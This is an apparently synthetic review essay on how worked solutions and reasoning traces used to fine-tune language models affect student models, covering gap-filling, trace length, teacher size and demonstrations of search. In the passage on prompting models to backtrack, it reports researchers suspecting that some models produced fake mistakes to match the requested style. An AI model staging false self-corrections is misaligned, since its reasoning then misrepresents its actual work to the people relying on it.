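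The function V doesn't take the reader into account. In slides about *Mind the Gap*, the researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to design and that complete solutions exist only in theory. As a stand-in, they used ScaleQuestMath, a dataset of about a million mathematics problems with fairly full solutions.

Before trying to fill any gaps, they deleted steps from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems with worked solutions. They removed one, two or three intermediate lines at random from each solution that had enough of them. In another version, they removed everything except the final line. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K every 10 updates. The right-hand column shows the average of the last ten tests.

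| Lines deleted from each solution | Accuracy after 200 updates (%) | Average over the last 100 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.63 | 69.4 |
| One | 62.77 | 64.7 |
| Two | 60.35 | 56.4 |
| Three | 39.80 | 35.7 |
| All but the final line | 13.65 | 16.1 |

The reported loss of up to 27.83 percentage points is the difference in accuracy at the last test between training with no deletions and training with three. Accuracy in the three-deletion run ranged from 27% to 48% over the last 100 updates, so the average is a better guide, and it gives a larger loss of about 34 points. Training on solutions with three lines missing seems to have left the model worse off than before, when it got 54% with four worked examples in its prompt.

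This is strong evidence that gaps can do damage, but it's less clear how. A student that imitates solutions with missing lines learns to leave those lines out of its own answers. It then has less written working to build on, and Ariel and colleagues found that written working adds dozens of points on these same problems. The student might be able to do each step and still fail because it no longer writes the steps down. Some training methods try to teach a model to skip steps safely, but this experiment only removed the steps.

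The deletions were also random, whereas a surgeon or a geometry teacher tends to omit what seems obvious. A random deletion may remove the one line that introduces a number the next line uses. Grade-school solutions are short, too, so removing three lines may leave little except the answer. The loss from a typical expert's omissions is probably well below 34 points.

### A model that finds and fills gaps

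Xu and colleagues trained a model called CoT-Bridge to repair existing solutions, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba. For training data, they took solutions of at least six steps from ScaleQuestMath and deleted one or two steps, or up to three from solutions with more than ten. They always kept the final step, and they left a fifth of the solutions whole so that the model would learn when to add nothing. In each of the resulting 588,000 training examples, the input was a solution with numbered steps, and the target output was the position of every gap and the missing text.

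CoT-Bridge found 78% of the deletions in solutions held back from training, and 78% of the gaps it reported were in the right place. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that was given instructions but not trained on the task, scored about 34% on both measures. Some of the reported gaps that were counted as mistakes may have been real gaps already in the original solutions.

The researchers then ran CoT-Bridge over MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, a set of 859,000 problems from examinations, competitions and online forums. It inserted about 1.8 steps per solution in MetaMathQA and 1.9 in NuminaMath. They trained two students, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the original and repaired versions, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, they also had the untrained 72B model fill the gaps.

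One of the six tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems but counts for as much in the average as tests with hundreds. The figures in brackets show the change without it.

| Student and training set | Original solutions (%) | Change, gaps filled by untrained 72B model (points) | Change, gaps filled by CoT-Bridge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | −1.98 (+0.6) | +1.35 (+1.4) |
| Llama, NuminaMath | 43.87 | +4.54 (+2.4) | +5.87 (+3.9) |
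| Qwen, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | +2.27 (+1.5) | +3.36 (+2.5) |
| Qwen, NuminaMath | 52.87 | +1.50 (+0.3) | +3.39 (+1.6) |

CoT-Bridge helped in all four cases and beat the larger 72B model each time. Without AMC23, the gains are smaller but remain. The 72B model's loss of 1.98 points comes entirely from AMC23, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 2.5%, a difference of six problems. Its insertions helped slightly on the other five tests, so the loss is weak evidence that filling gaps badly does harm.

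The benefit also lasted through further training and extended to other tasks. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen student that had started from repaired NuminaMath solutions was 3.10 points ahead of the one that had not, almost the same lead as before. On five tests of logical reasoning, training on repaired solutions raised Llama's average by 2.99 points and Qwen's by 0.99, though Qwen lost nearly 3 points on one test.

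### Placement, length and style

Repaired solutions are longer than the originals, and a language model wrote the extra lines. Either difference could help a student even if the extra lines supplied no missing steps.

To test whether placement matters, the researchers trained a second version of CoT-Bridge to write a step at any given position, then gave it random positions. With Qwen as the student, random insertions gained 1.82 points on MetaMathQA and 0.64 on NuminaMath, compared with 3.36 and 3.39 for insertions at the gaps CoT-Bridge had found. With Llama on MetaMathQA, random insertions gained nothing. Across these three cases, inserting steps at the gaps CoT-Bridge had found gained about 1.4 to 2.8 points more than inserting them at random.

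Llama's gain on NuminaMath, the largest in the study, seems to depend less on where steps are inserted. On two harder tests, AMC23 and a set of olympiad problems, random insertions added 13.75 and 4.85 points, about as much as the 15.63 and 3.55 added by insertions at detected gaps. But a random position will sometimes fall on a real gap, particularly in a short solution, so the gains from random insertion don't all come from added length.

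Style probably doesn't explain everything either. The 72B model belongs to the same Qwen family as CoT-Bridge, but its insertions helped less than CoT-Bridge's. In another experiment, the 72B model wrote the original solutions, so both the solutions and the insertions came from Qwen models. CoT-Bridge still raised the student's average from 55.23% to 58.25%. When the researchers instead had the 72B model write four solutions per problem and kept only the correct ones, the student reached 60.44% without gap-filling and 61.81% with it. Even a strong model's solutions seem to have gaps worth filling, but generating several solutions and keeping the correct ones helped more.

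A fairer test of length would add the same number of words to each solution without adding new results, for instance by restating earlier lines. The random insertions come closest to this test, and they suggest that between none and about half of Qwen's gain and Llama's gain on MetaMathQA would have come from adding extra steps of any kind.

On NuminaMath, 43% of the inserted lines came at the start of a solution, where they tended to set out the goal or a plan. That is closer to giving the reasons for a step than to supplying a missing calculation. Retraining Qwen without these opening lines lowered its average by 2.37 points. The drop was 3.41 points without the middle lines and 3.04 without the closing ones, which mostly check or sum up the result.

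These losses are hard to trust because they add up to 8.8 points, while all the insertions together gained only 3.39. The closing insertions were just 1.9% of the total, so it would be surprising if they accounted for most of the benefit. More likely, results vary by a point or more between training runs. If so, Llama's gain of 1.35 points on MetaMathQA could be partly luck, while its gain of 5.87 on NuminaMath is less likely to be. The agreement across all four cases is stronger evidence than any single case.

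Some of the inserted steps are probably wrong. The researchers scored them with a model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning, and about 2% of those on NuminaMath scored below 0.1 out of 1. Removing those steps lowered the student's average by 1.2 points, so they can't have done much harm. But the scoring model is also from the Qwen family and may score text that resembles its own too highly. The researchers note that they tested no student larger than 8 billion parameters and trained CoT-Bridge only on mathematics.

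### Extensions and objections from 2026

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) extends the same idea from worked solutions to the ordinary text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. A teacher model inserts thoughts into this text where the reasoning is implicit. The student learns to produce both the text and the thoughts, then practises writing better thoughts with another model as judge. This would matter if experts leave out steps in most of what they write, as the surgeons' omissions suggest.

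A gap-filler can also make a bad solution look better. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) objects that methods like CoT-Bridge fill a gap using the lines on either side of it, which nobody has checked. Suppose a solution mistakenly arrives at 2(x + 3) = 13 and then skips to x = 3.5. The natural line to insert is x + 3 = 6.5, which follows from the 13 and leaves the mistake in place. The paper proposes filling gaps only between steps that a symbolic program has verified, which limits the method to subjects where such a program exists.

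*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* poses a more basic challenge to this view. Its experiments replaced the beginning, middle or end of reasoning traces and measured perplexity on the final answer, which is lower when the answer is more predictable to the model. Replacing the middle made the answer more predictable, while replacing the beginning or end made it less predictable. The paper's suggested explanation is that the middle of a trace is often redundant and that a model can fill in missing parts itself during training.

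This seems to contradict the deletion experiment, but one result measures perplexity on an answer and the other measures accuracy after training, and the demonstrations were probably very different. In a short grade-school solution, nearly every line produces a number that a later line uses. A long trace from a reasoning model may repeat the same calculation several times and check it at the end, so a student can still find the result elsewhere if a passage is removed from the middle.

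## The view that demonstrations should be fitted to the learner

People who hold a second view think a demonstration is complete or incomplete only for a particular learner, so completeness can't be judged, as Xu and colleagues try to judge it, without considering who will read the solution. A student that can already get from 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 to x = 4 in one step loses little if the demonstration leaves out 2(x + 3) = 14 and x + 3 = 7. On this view, a teacher who adds lines without checking what the learner can do may add the wrong ones, or too many.

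### When guidance gets in the way

Psychologists call one version of this problem the expertise reversal effect. Its main source is a 2003 review by Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller. According to a newsletter summary, *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, the review found that teaching techniques that work very well with beginners can stop working with more experienced learners, and can even do harm.

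The usual explanation again involves working memory. Extra lines reduce the load on a beginner's working memory, but someone who can already see how to proceed still has to read them and match them to what she knows, which takes effort and teaches her nothing. Kalyuga writes in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that how well a technique works depends on how it fits the learner's existing knowledge.

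The evidence for the effect is fairly broad. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, whose pooled results from 176 effect sizes in 60 studies support it. But these studies cover many kinds of help, so a teacher can't use them to decide how many lines to put in a solution.

The effect may not carry over directly to language models, where it would imply that the weakest students need the most detailed demonstrations. Fine-tuning teaches a model to write every line it was shown, and it can make a mistake on any of them. Extra detail therefore gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake, while a human beginner can read the extra lines without having to recite them afterwards.

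### How many lines suit which student

*D-COT* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to rise with trace length up to a point and then fall, and that the best length is shorter for small models. It attributes this to errors, which build up over a long chain and which small models make more often at each step.

That explanation leaves out the benefit of smaller steps, which a rough calculation can put back in. Suppose a problem takes W basic operations, spread evenly over k lines. On each line the student may miscopy something, with probability a. It may also fail because the line does too much at once, with a probability of b times the square of the number of operations on the line. The expected number of errors is then

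k × (a + b(W/k)²) = ak + bW²/k

which is smallest when k = W√(b/a). For a problem with 12 operations, a student with a = 0.01 and b = 0.0025 does best with six lines. If it miscopied four times as often, it would do best with three. If it were instead four times as likely to fail at combining operations, it would do best with 12. Both changes make the student weaker, but they call for opposite repairs. Human beginners, with their crowded working memory, may be more like the student that needs 12 lines, and small language models may be more like the one that needs three.

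Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language models in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write each training solution at six levels of detail. In one problem, a town of 684 people grows by 25% and then shrinks by 40%. A simple solution multiplies 684 by 1.25 to get 855, then 855 by 0.60 to get 513. A detailed one calculates that 25% of 684 is 171 and adds it, then calculates that 40% of 855 is 342 and subtracts it. For each change, the simple solution merges two operations into one, much as Anderson's rules merge with practice.

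They trained students on each level separately and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems and three of general-knowledge questions. The table shows three of the students' accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and their average accuracy over all seven sets. BLOOM is an older model and by far the weakest of the three.

| Student and test | Level 1 (least detail) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (most detail) |
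|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 3B, GSM8K | 18.2 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 59.6 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| BLOOM 3B, all seven | 33.6 | 34.5 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Gemma 2B, all seven | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all seven | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

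Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger students gain from finer steps while weaker ones do best at a middle level. The averages give this some support, since Llama does best at level 6, the finest, and BLOOM does worst there. But no student's average varies by much more than two points across the six levels, and on GSM8K the finest level lowers Llama's score nearly as much as it lowers BLOOM's. The clearest case of harm from finer steps is BLOOM on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where accuracy falls from 57.4% at level 1 to 51.6% at level 6.

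On word problems, most of the gain comes from moving beyond the barest solutions. BLOOM's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, rises from 15.4% at level 1 to 23.7% at level 2 and then hardly changes. So a student may need some steps, but beyond that the number may not matter much.

Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, found even less effect. They trained T5-base, a small older model, on four sets of questions, using the least and most detailed of Chen's levels and summaries of the traces, and saw only small differences with no clear pattern. They suggest that once a student has a minimum of reasoning to learn from, more detail neither helps nor hurts. Their training method may partly explain this, because it teaches the student to give answers and to write reasoning as two separate tasks.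 The student doesn't have to write out its steps before answering, so it has less to gain or lose from detailed ones. Three of the four sets also depend mostly on general knowledge, where a missing calculation matters less.

The kind of problem may matter as much as the student. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) tested a more complex kind of training data, called "reverse" augmentation, on students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On tasks where the added complexity helped, the two smallest students also gained substantially. On GSM8K and a set of science questions, the more complex data did more harm than good.

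### Stronger teachers and longer traces

A broader claim is that the teacher should also fit the learner. In February 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues reported that student models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They called this the small-model learnability gap, and others call it the capacity gap.

Yuetai Li's group made two comparisons, both using solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. In the first, the teachers were two Qwen2.5 models, one with 3 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. In the second, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long ones. The group kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which left 4,539 in the first comparison and 5,383 in the second. Any difference between the students should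 therefore come from the solutions themselves.

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 500 MATH problems in *MI-Distillation*. Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better after training on short traces, while a student with 7 billion did slightly better after training on long ones.

Yuetai Li's group proposed mixed distillation as a remedy. It combines long traces with short ones, or a strong teacher's traces with a weak teacher's, in a ratio of four to one. In their tests, this appeared to work better than using a single kind of trace.

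In 2026, Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined these comparisons using the published data and code. They began by testing the students before any training, which the original study hadn't done. Most of the distilled students scored lower on the mathematics tests than they had before training. The original study had mostly compared how much each kind of trace harmed the students, which may not show which kind teaches better when training works.

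They also found a flaw in the evidence for mixing. The mixed runs used 20 examples per parameter update and the ordinary runs used two, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates. When training harms a student, making fewer updates may simply reduce the harm. With equal batch sizes, a 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the large teacher's traces did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. But this student was larger than those for which Yuetai Li's group had reported a problem, so mixing could still help smaller students.

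Keeping only the problems that both teachers solve is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reasoning. But it removes one of a strong teacher's main advantages, which is that it solves more problems and so supplies more demonstrations.

For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers did far better than the students. The tasks include sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. Each teacher supplied all its correct solutions, up to 150 per task. The percentages below are averages of the published results over the 15 tasks. The "before training" column covers all the puzzles, and the other columns cover only the 40% held back for testing.

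| Student (parameters) | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-trace teacher | Long-trace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| 7 billion | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.6 |

Distillation clearly helped here. The long-trace teacher was slightly better for the three smaller students, the opposite of what the learnability gap predicts. The larger teacher was better for every student except the smallest, which scored 4.4 points higher with the smaller, 14-billion-parameter teacher.

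For each task, Kajitsuka and colleagues checked whether a weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost its lead as student size increased. They found this pattern in eight of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped when they compared teacher sizes, but in only two of ten when they compared short and long traces.

Much of the stronger teachers' advantage came from supplying more correct solutions. On a bracket-closing task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher supplied 90 and the smaller one 49, and their students' accuracies differed by 18.5 points on average. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the puzzles that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. Over all 15 tasks, this restriction put the smaller teacher's students ahead, by 65.7% to 64.3%.

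The number of solutions doesn't explain the smallest student's result, though. It did better with the smaller teacher even when the larger one supplied more solutions, and the gap was almost the same, 4.3 points, when both supplied equal numbers. The larger teacher's solutions themselves seem to have suited it less well.

The re-examination narrows the earlier claim but doesn't overturn it, and Kajitsuka and colleagues say they don't dispute that the gap exists. A stronger teacher is usually the better choice when it solves many more of the training problems, but a very small student may still do better with a weaker one. The result for long traces is harder to extend to other tasks. On these puzzles, the students of the long-trace teacher wrote about 340 to 450 tokens on average, less than twice as many as the students of the short-trace teacher, whereas traces for competition problems can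 run to many thousands.

### Testing a trace on the student

Comparing teachers can't show which individual solutions a student will find hard to follow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, propose a test called prefix recovery, which checks this before any training:

1. Take a correct solution and show the student the first 25% of it.
2. Have the student continue from there four times, and count how many continuations reach the right answer.
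3. Do the same with the first 50% of the solution, and again with the first 75%.
4. Divide the total number of successes by 12.

If a student succeeds in none of its four attempts after seeing 25% of a solution, one after 50% and all four after 75%, its recovery score is 5/12, or 42%. With so few attempts, the score for a single solution has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of solutions are much more reliable.

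Li and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 solutions with three Qwen3 models. They chose 500 "robust" solutions, on which the smallest model was likely to succeed, and 500 "fragile" ones, on which it was likely to fail. Solutions in the two groups were similar in length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

| Student (parameters) | All solutions (%) | Robust (%) | Fragile (%) | Gap (points) |
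|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71.0 | 94.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5 | 98.4 | 72.5 | 25.8 |
| 4 billion | 91.9 | 99.1 | 84.8 | 14.4 |

This is good evidence that the same correct text can be usable for one student and nearly useless for another. The shrinking gap is harder to interpret, because the fragile solutions are the ones that the 0.6-billion-parameter model found hard, and a larger model may find others hard. Li and colleagues would have had to sort the solutions again for each student to measure how unevenly the larger students perform across them. Students also had almost no room to improve on the robust solutions, so the gap was bound to shrink as they got better at the fragile ones.

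For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions was 65.7 points after it had seen 25% of the text, 48.9 after 50% and 23.4 after 75%. If a student fails after seeing 25% but succeeds after 75%, the part it can't do is probably in between. If it also succeeds after 50%, that part is probably in the second quarter. A student that fails even after 75% may be unable to do the last part either, and the whole solution may be beyond it. We learn less from a failure after 25% alone, because the opening of a solution may contain hardly any of the work.

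Prefix recovery doesn't distinguish skipped steps from other difficulties. A student may get stuck because the teacher jumped from 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 to x = 4, but it may also get stuck at a fully written step that is hard or uses strange notation. It may even succeed by using its own method instead of the teacher's, since the program checks only the final answer. One could test for a skipped step by adding the suspected missing line and measuring recovery again. If recovery rose sharply, and rose less when an uninformative line of the same length was added there instead, the omission would be the likely cause. Li and colleagues recommend breaking fragile solutions into smaller steps, but they didn't test whether this helps.

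They also tested another remedy, reverse-KL distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the token the teacher wrote, whereas this method compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's. The student therefore also learns which other continuations the teacher considers likely. On a set of hard problems, reverse-KL distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points when students trained on fragile solutions and by 8.8 when they trained on easier ones. Fragile solutions may therefore cause trouble partly because they show only one way to continue. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, so it is seldom an option with commercial teachers.

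### Missing steps, length or unfamiliar style

A correct trace may suit a student badly because it skips steps the student needs, is too long for the student to reproduce, or is written in an unfamiliar style. Comparing a teacher that writes short traces with one that writes long traces varies all three factors at once, but a few experiments come closer to separating them.

Chen and colleagues separated the effect of missing steps from that of length by padding the least detailed solutions with filler until they were about as long as the level 5 solutions. They then trained Gemma 2B on each version. On GSM8K, the student scored 47.6% with the bare solutions, 46.6% with the padded ones and 52.9% with the detailed ones. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it scored 40.2%, 37.8% and 42.5%. Length alone seems to have lowered accuracy by one to two points, while real steps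 raised it by about five or six points over filler of the same length. The experiment used one student and solutions of at most about 220 tokens, so length could lower accuracy more in long traces.

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that missing steps matter in themselves. In one task, a small model trained from scratch had to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. It trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers, and the researchers tested it on lists of 10. The model got 75% of the new lists right when its training examples showed every step. When they showed only answers, it got 14% right, despite scoring 97% on the familiar lengths. Deleting half or more of the steps at random also made the model worse at new lengths. Neither of the other explanations fits this result well. The model had no earlier habits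 for the demonstrations to clash with, and deleting steps made the solutions shorter, which should have helped if length were the problem.

Some of the harm from long traces comes from students running out of room to answer, which may make them look less able to learn from such traces than they are. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained three students of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions that ranged from very long to short. The students became more accurate as the solutions got shorter, mostly because they finished more of their answers before the token limit. Among finished answers, accuracy fell as the solutions got shorter in eight of the nine combinations of teachers and student. That comparison somewhat favours the long traces, because the students that imitated them tended to finish only the easier problems.

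Long traces can also weaken training. The loss counts every token, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skip-Thinking* that the few tokens on which later steps depend have little influence on each update because they make up a tiny part of a long trace. They train on one chunk of the trace at a time so that summaries and transitions don't dilute the chunks that contain the reasoning.

The evidence on style is weaker. Chen, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its solutions in other formats at the same level of detail. A version that translated the reasoning into logical symbols lowered the accuracy of all seven students, by 5 to 14 points on a set of elementary science questions and by 2 to 6 on GSM8K. For the three students in the table of detail levels, the loss on the science questions was larger than the difference between the best and worst levels of detail, so the paper's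 conclusion that format has little effect on small models seems too strong. The symbols may have been unfamiliar to the students, but the translation may also have lost some of the meaning, because everyday facts are hard to put into logical notation.

The same study also compared solutions written by people and by models. In mathematics, students learned more from the models' solutions, even though the human ones were nearly all correct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, students learned more from the human solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the human mathematics solutions often lack a careful step-by-step structure. That would fit with experts skipping steps, but people also write in a different style from models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from that of skipped steps.

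Lan and colleagues tried to vary the style of reasoning gradually by averaging the parameters of a long-trace and a short-trace teacher in different proportions. The two teachers came from the same family and had similar knowledge. Students with 3 billion parameters usually learned most from one of the resulting intermediate teachers. But the solutions' length and accuracy changed along with their style, so the result could be due to any of the three.

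Kim and colleagues blended teachers in the same way. In one of their three pairs, the first step away from the long-trace teacher halved the length of the solutions before the format changed. The blended teacher still separated its thinking from its answer and began its thinking in the same way. But the shorter solutions contained less than a third as many signs of hesitation and fresh attempts, so making a long trace short enough for a small student may also remove much of the search.

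## The view that demonstrations should show the search, failed attempts included

A demonstration can contain every line of a solution, at a level of detail that suits the learner, without showing how anyone found it. The expert who solved 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 began by expanding the bracket and then went back, but her clean solution leaves this out. The omission does little harm for such an easy equation, since a student who applies the usual steps in order will reach x = 4 anyway. People who hold a third view argue that on hard problems the abandoned attempts are most of the work, and that a learner who never sees them won't learn how to do that work.

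### Solutions that hide how they were found

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, make this argument using a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three of them on a line. A line through one point turns clockwise about it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Can one choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely often?

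The solution takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side, and this split stays the same as the line turns. Every other point also has a line through it that splits the points in the same way. At some moment the turning line is parallel to that line, and two parallel lines that split the points identically must coincide. So the turning line passes through every point.

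The solution requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outline formed by the outermost points), which don't work here. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings. Whoever wrote the solution already knew the whole argument, so a reader can check each sentence but can't tell until near the end why anyone would start with a line that halves the points.

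Xiang and colleagues express this as a formula. In an easy problem, the written steps s₁, …, sₙ and the answer a follow from the question q one at a time, in the order in which they appear. In a hard problem, the solver first goes through a series of unwritten thoughts z₁, …, z_K, including the failed ones, and only then writes the solution:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

The probability of a particular solution then depends on all the explorations that could have led to it:

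p(s₁, …, sₙ, a | q) ∝ Σ p(s₁, …, sₙ, a | z₁, …, z_K, q) × p(z₁ | q) × p(z₂ | z₁, q) × …

where the sum runs over possible explorations. Xiang and colleagues call the sequence of z's a "meta chain of thought".

In principle, a model could write the solution from left to right without exploring on the page, because each next token still has a correct probability. But it would have to explore internally before writing the first token, and its fixed number of layers limits this just as it limits unwritten calculation. Fine-tuning on the finished proof trains the student to open with a halving line after this particular question, but gives it no practice in finding such a line. On a new problem, the student may therefore write an equally confident opening that it can't justify.

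Some of the evidence for showing the search is indirect. On the easiest problems of one competition benchmark, OpenAI's o1 models wrote about as many tokens as people do in their solutions. On harder problems they wrote far more, and their lead over other models grew. That fits the view that showing the search helps, but o1 differs from the other models in more than the length of its traces. A maze experiment is better controlled. Small models trained on a search program's full log did better than models trained only on the final route, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. In another experiment, a model with 124 million parameters improved from 78% to 94% on hard mathematics problems when researchers added deliberate mistakes to its training solutions, each followed immediately by a marker and the correct step.

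Xiang and colleagues also found that prompting existing models to think aloud, check themselves and backtrack made them appear to search but didn't consistently improve their accuracy. Under the most demanding prompt, about 26% of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions contained an admission of a mistake or doubt, compared with under 0.5% for models given ordinary prompts. Solutions that contained corrections were more likely to end in a wrong answer. This may be because hard problems lead to more corrections, but the researchers suspect that some models were producing fake mistakes to match the requested style.

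They expected that models would need demonstrations of search before reinforcement learning could improve on them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in the same month, began to stop and restart its reasoning without any such demonstrations. A large model can therefore learn to search without being shown how, but this doesn't settle whether demonstrations of search help a weaker model.

### Search in number games

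A program can write both a search and its clean solution for a game, so the two can be compared directly. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 8, 5, 3 and 2 and the target is 14. A search might start with 8 + 5 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16, then try 16 + 2 = 18, which misses the target. It then returns to 16 and 2 and tries 16 − 2 = 14. The clean solution has the same steps except 16 + 2 = 18.

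Gandhi and colleagues trained one 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 searches and another on the shortest correct solutions to the same problems. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems and the other solved 25.7%, although only 57% of the searches in the training set had reached the target. Each search included the numbers still available, the comparison with the target and the point it went back to, so the model always had the current position in its context.

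A search takes many more tokens than a solution, so a model trained to write out its search uses more computation on each problem than a model trained only on solutions. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, corrected for this by letting the solution-only model make many separate attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the solution-only model did better on Countdown, and the searching model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

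On Countdown, the searching model copied the way the search program worked, including its wasted effort. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program did, while the solution-only model found quicker routes of its own. Writing out every step of the search also seems to have made the model less likely to work things out internally. A demonstration of search can evidently include too many steps, because when Qin and colleagues left one out of each search, so that the model had to look one move ahead, it did about as well as the solution-only model.

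The difference between the games probably has to do with how much progress a solver loses by starting again. Countdown with four numbers has 1,152 possible paths, so repeated guessing has a fair chance of finding a solution. A hard Sudoku grid has about 60 empty cells, which must all be right, and a solver who starts again loses every cell that was already correct. Repeated attempts also require a program that can recognise a right answer.

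### What contest solvers wrote down

If demonstrations leave out the search, one could ask experts to write it down. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Their volunteers, former competitors in mathematics contests who are now students, professors and engineers, solved 50 problems of roughly AIME difficulty or above and documented their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would.

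The results were disappointing, so they revised the solutions three times. The second version had marked phases, including "But wait..." where the solver ran into a mistake or obstacle. The third added simple special cases near the start, as a teacher might. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. This model had not been trained to produce long reasoning traces. They also fine-tuned it on 50 traces for the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. They tested the resulting models on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each.

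| Training text (50 solutions) | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1: detailed thinking | 2,679 | 5.5 |
| Human, version 2: marked phases and obstacles | 2,840 | 5.0 |
| Human, version 3: special cases added | 3,088 | 3.9 |
| Human, version 4: order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.5 |
| Version 4, edited by a language model | 2,591 | 7.8 |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw QwQ examples | 1,367 | 10.0 |
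| QwQ traces, right answers | 3,444 | 19.3 |
| QwQ traces, wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.2 |
| QwQ traces, common phrases of hesitation removed | 3,279 | 18.7 |
| QwQ traces, short | 2,421 | 19.7 |
| QwQ traces, long | 6,049 | 23.3 |

The gap between the human and QwQ texts is far too large to be due to chance. Length doesn't explain it, because the short QwQ traces were shorter than any of the four human versions and still gave 19.7%. Phrases such as "but wait" made little difference. Nor did it matter much whether the final answers were correct, since training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked at least as well as training on the others. The student must have learned something about how the reasoning proceeds.

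One explanation Du and colleagues offer is that people reconstruct their reasoning afterward. A model working on a triangle might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who has already solved the problem tends to state the conclusion first and then support it. The fourth version was meant to correct this, but putting a finished argument into a more natural order doesn't recover the order in which the solver thought, or the attempts the solver has forgotten. Some solvers may also have had few failed attempts to report. Koedinger and Anderson's geometry solver had a plan in 13 seconds and never seems to have considered a wrong one. Recording people as they talk through a problem for the first time would be a better test of whether they reconstruct their reasoning.

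The other explanation is that several people wrote the solutions in different styles, and 50 examples are too few to learn from such a mixture. The edited versions give this some support, because the language model that was told to add self-checks also made the text shorter and more uniform, and accuracy rose. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points to a related cause, the distance between the demonstrator's style and the student's. In its experiments, students learned more from model-written traces with wrong final answers than from correct human solutions, and paraphrasing the human solutions in a style closer to the model's own helped. QwQ's traces were probably easy for another Qwen model to learn from.

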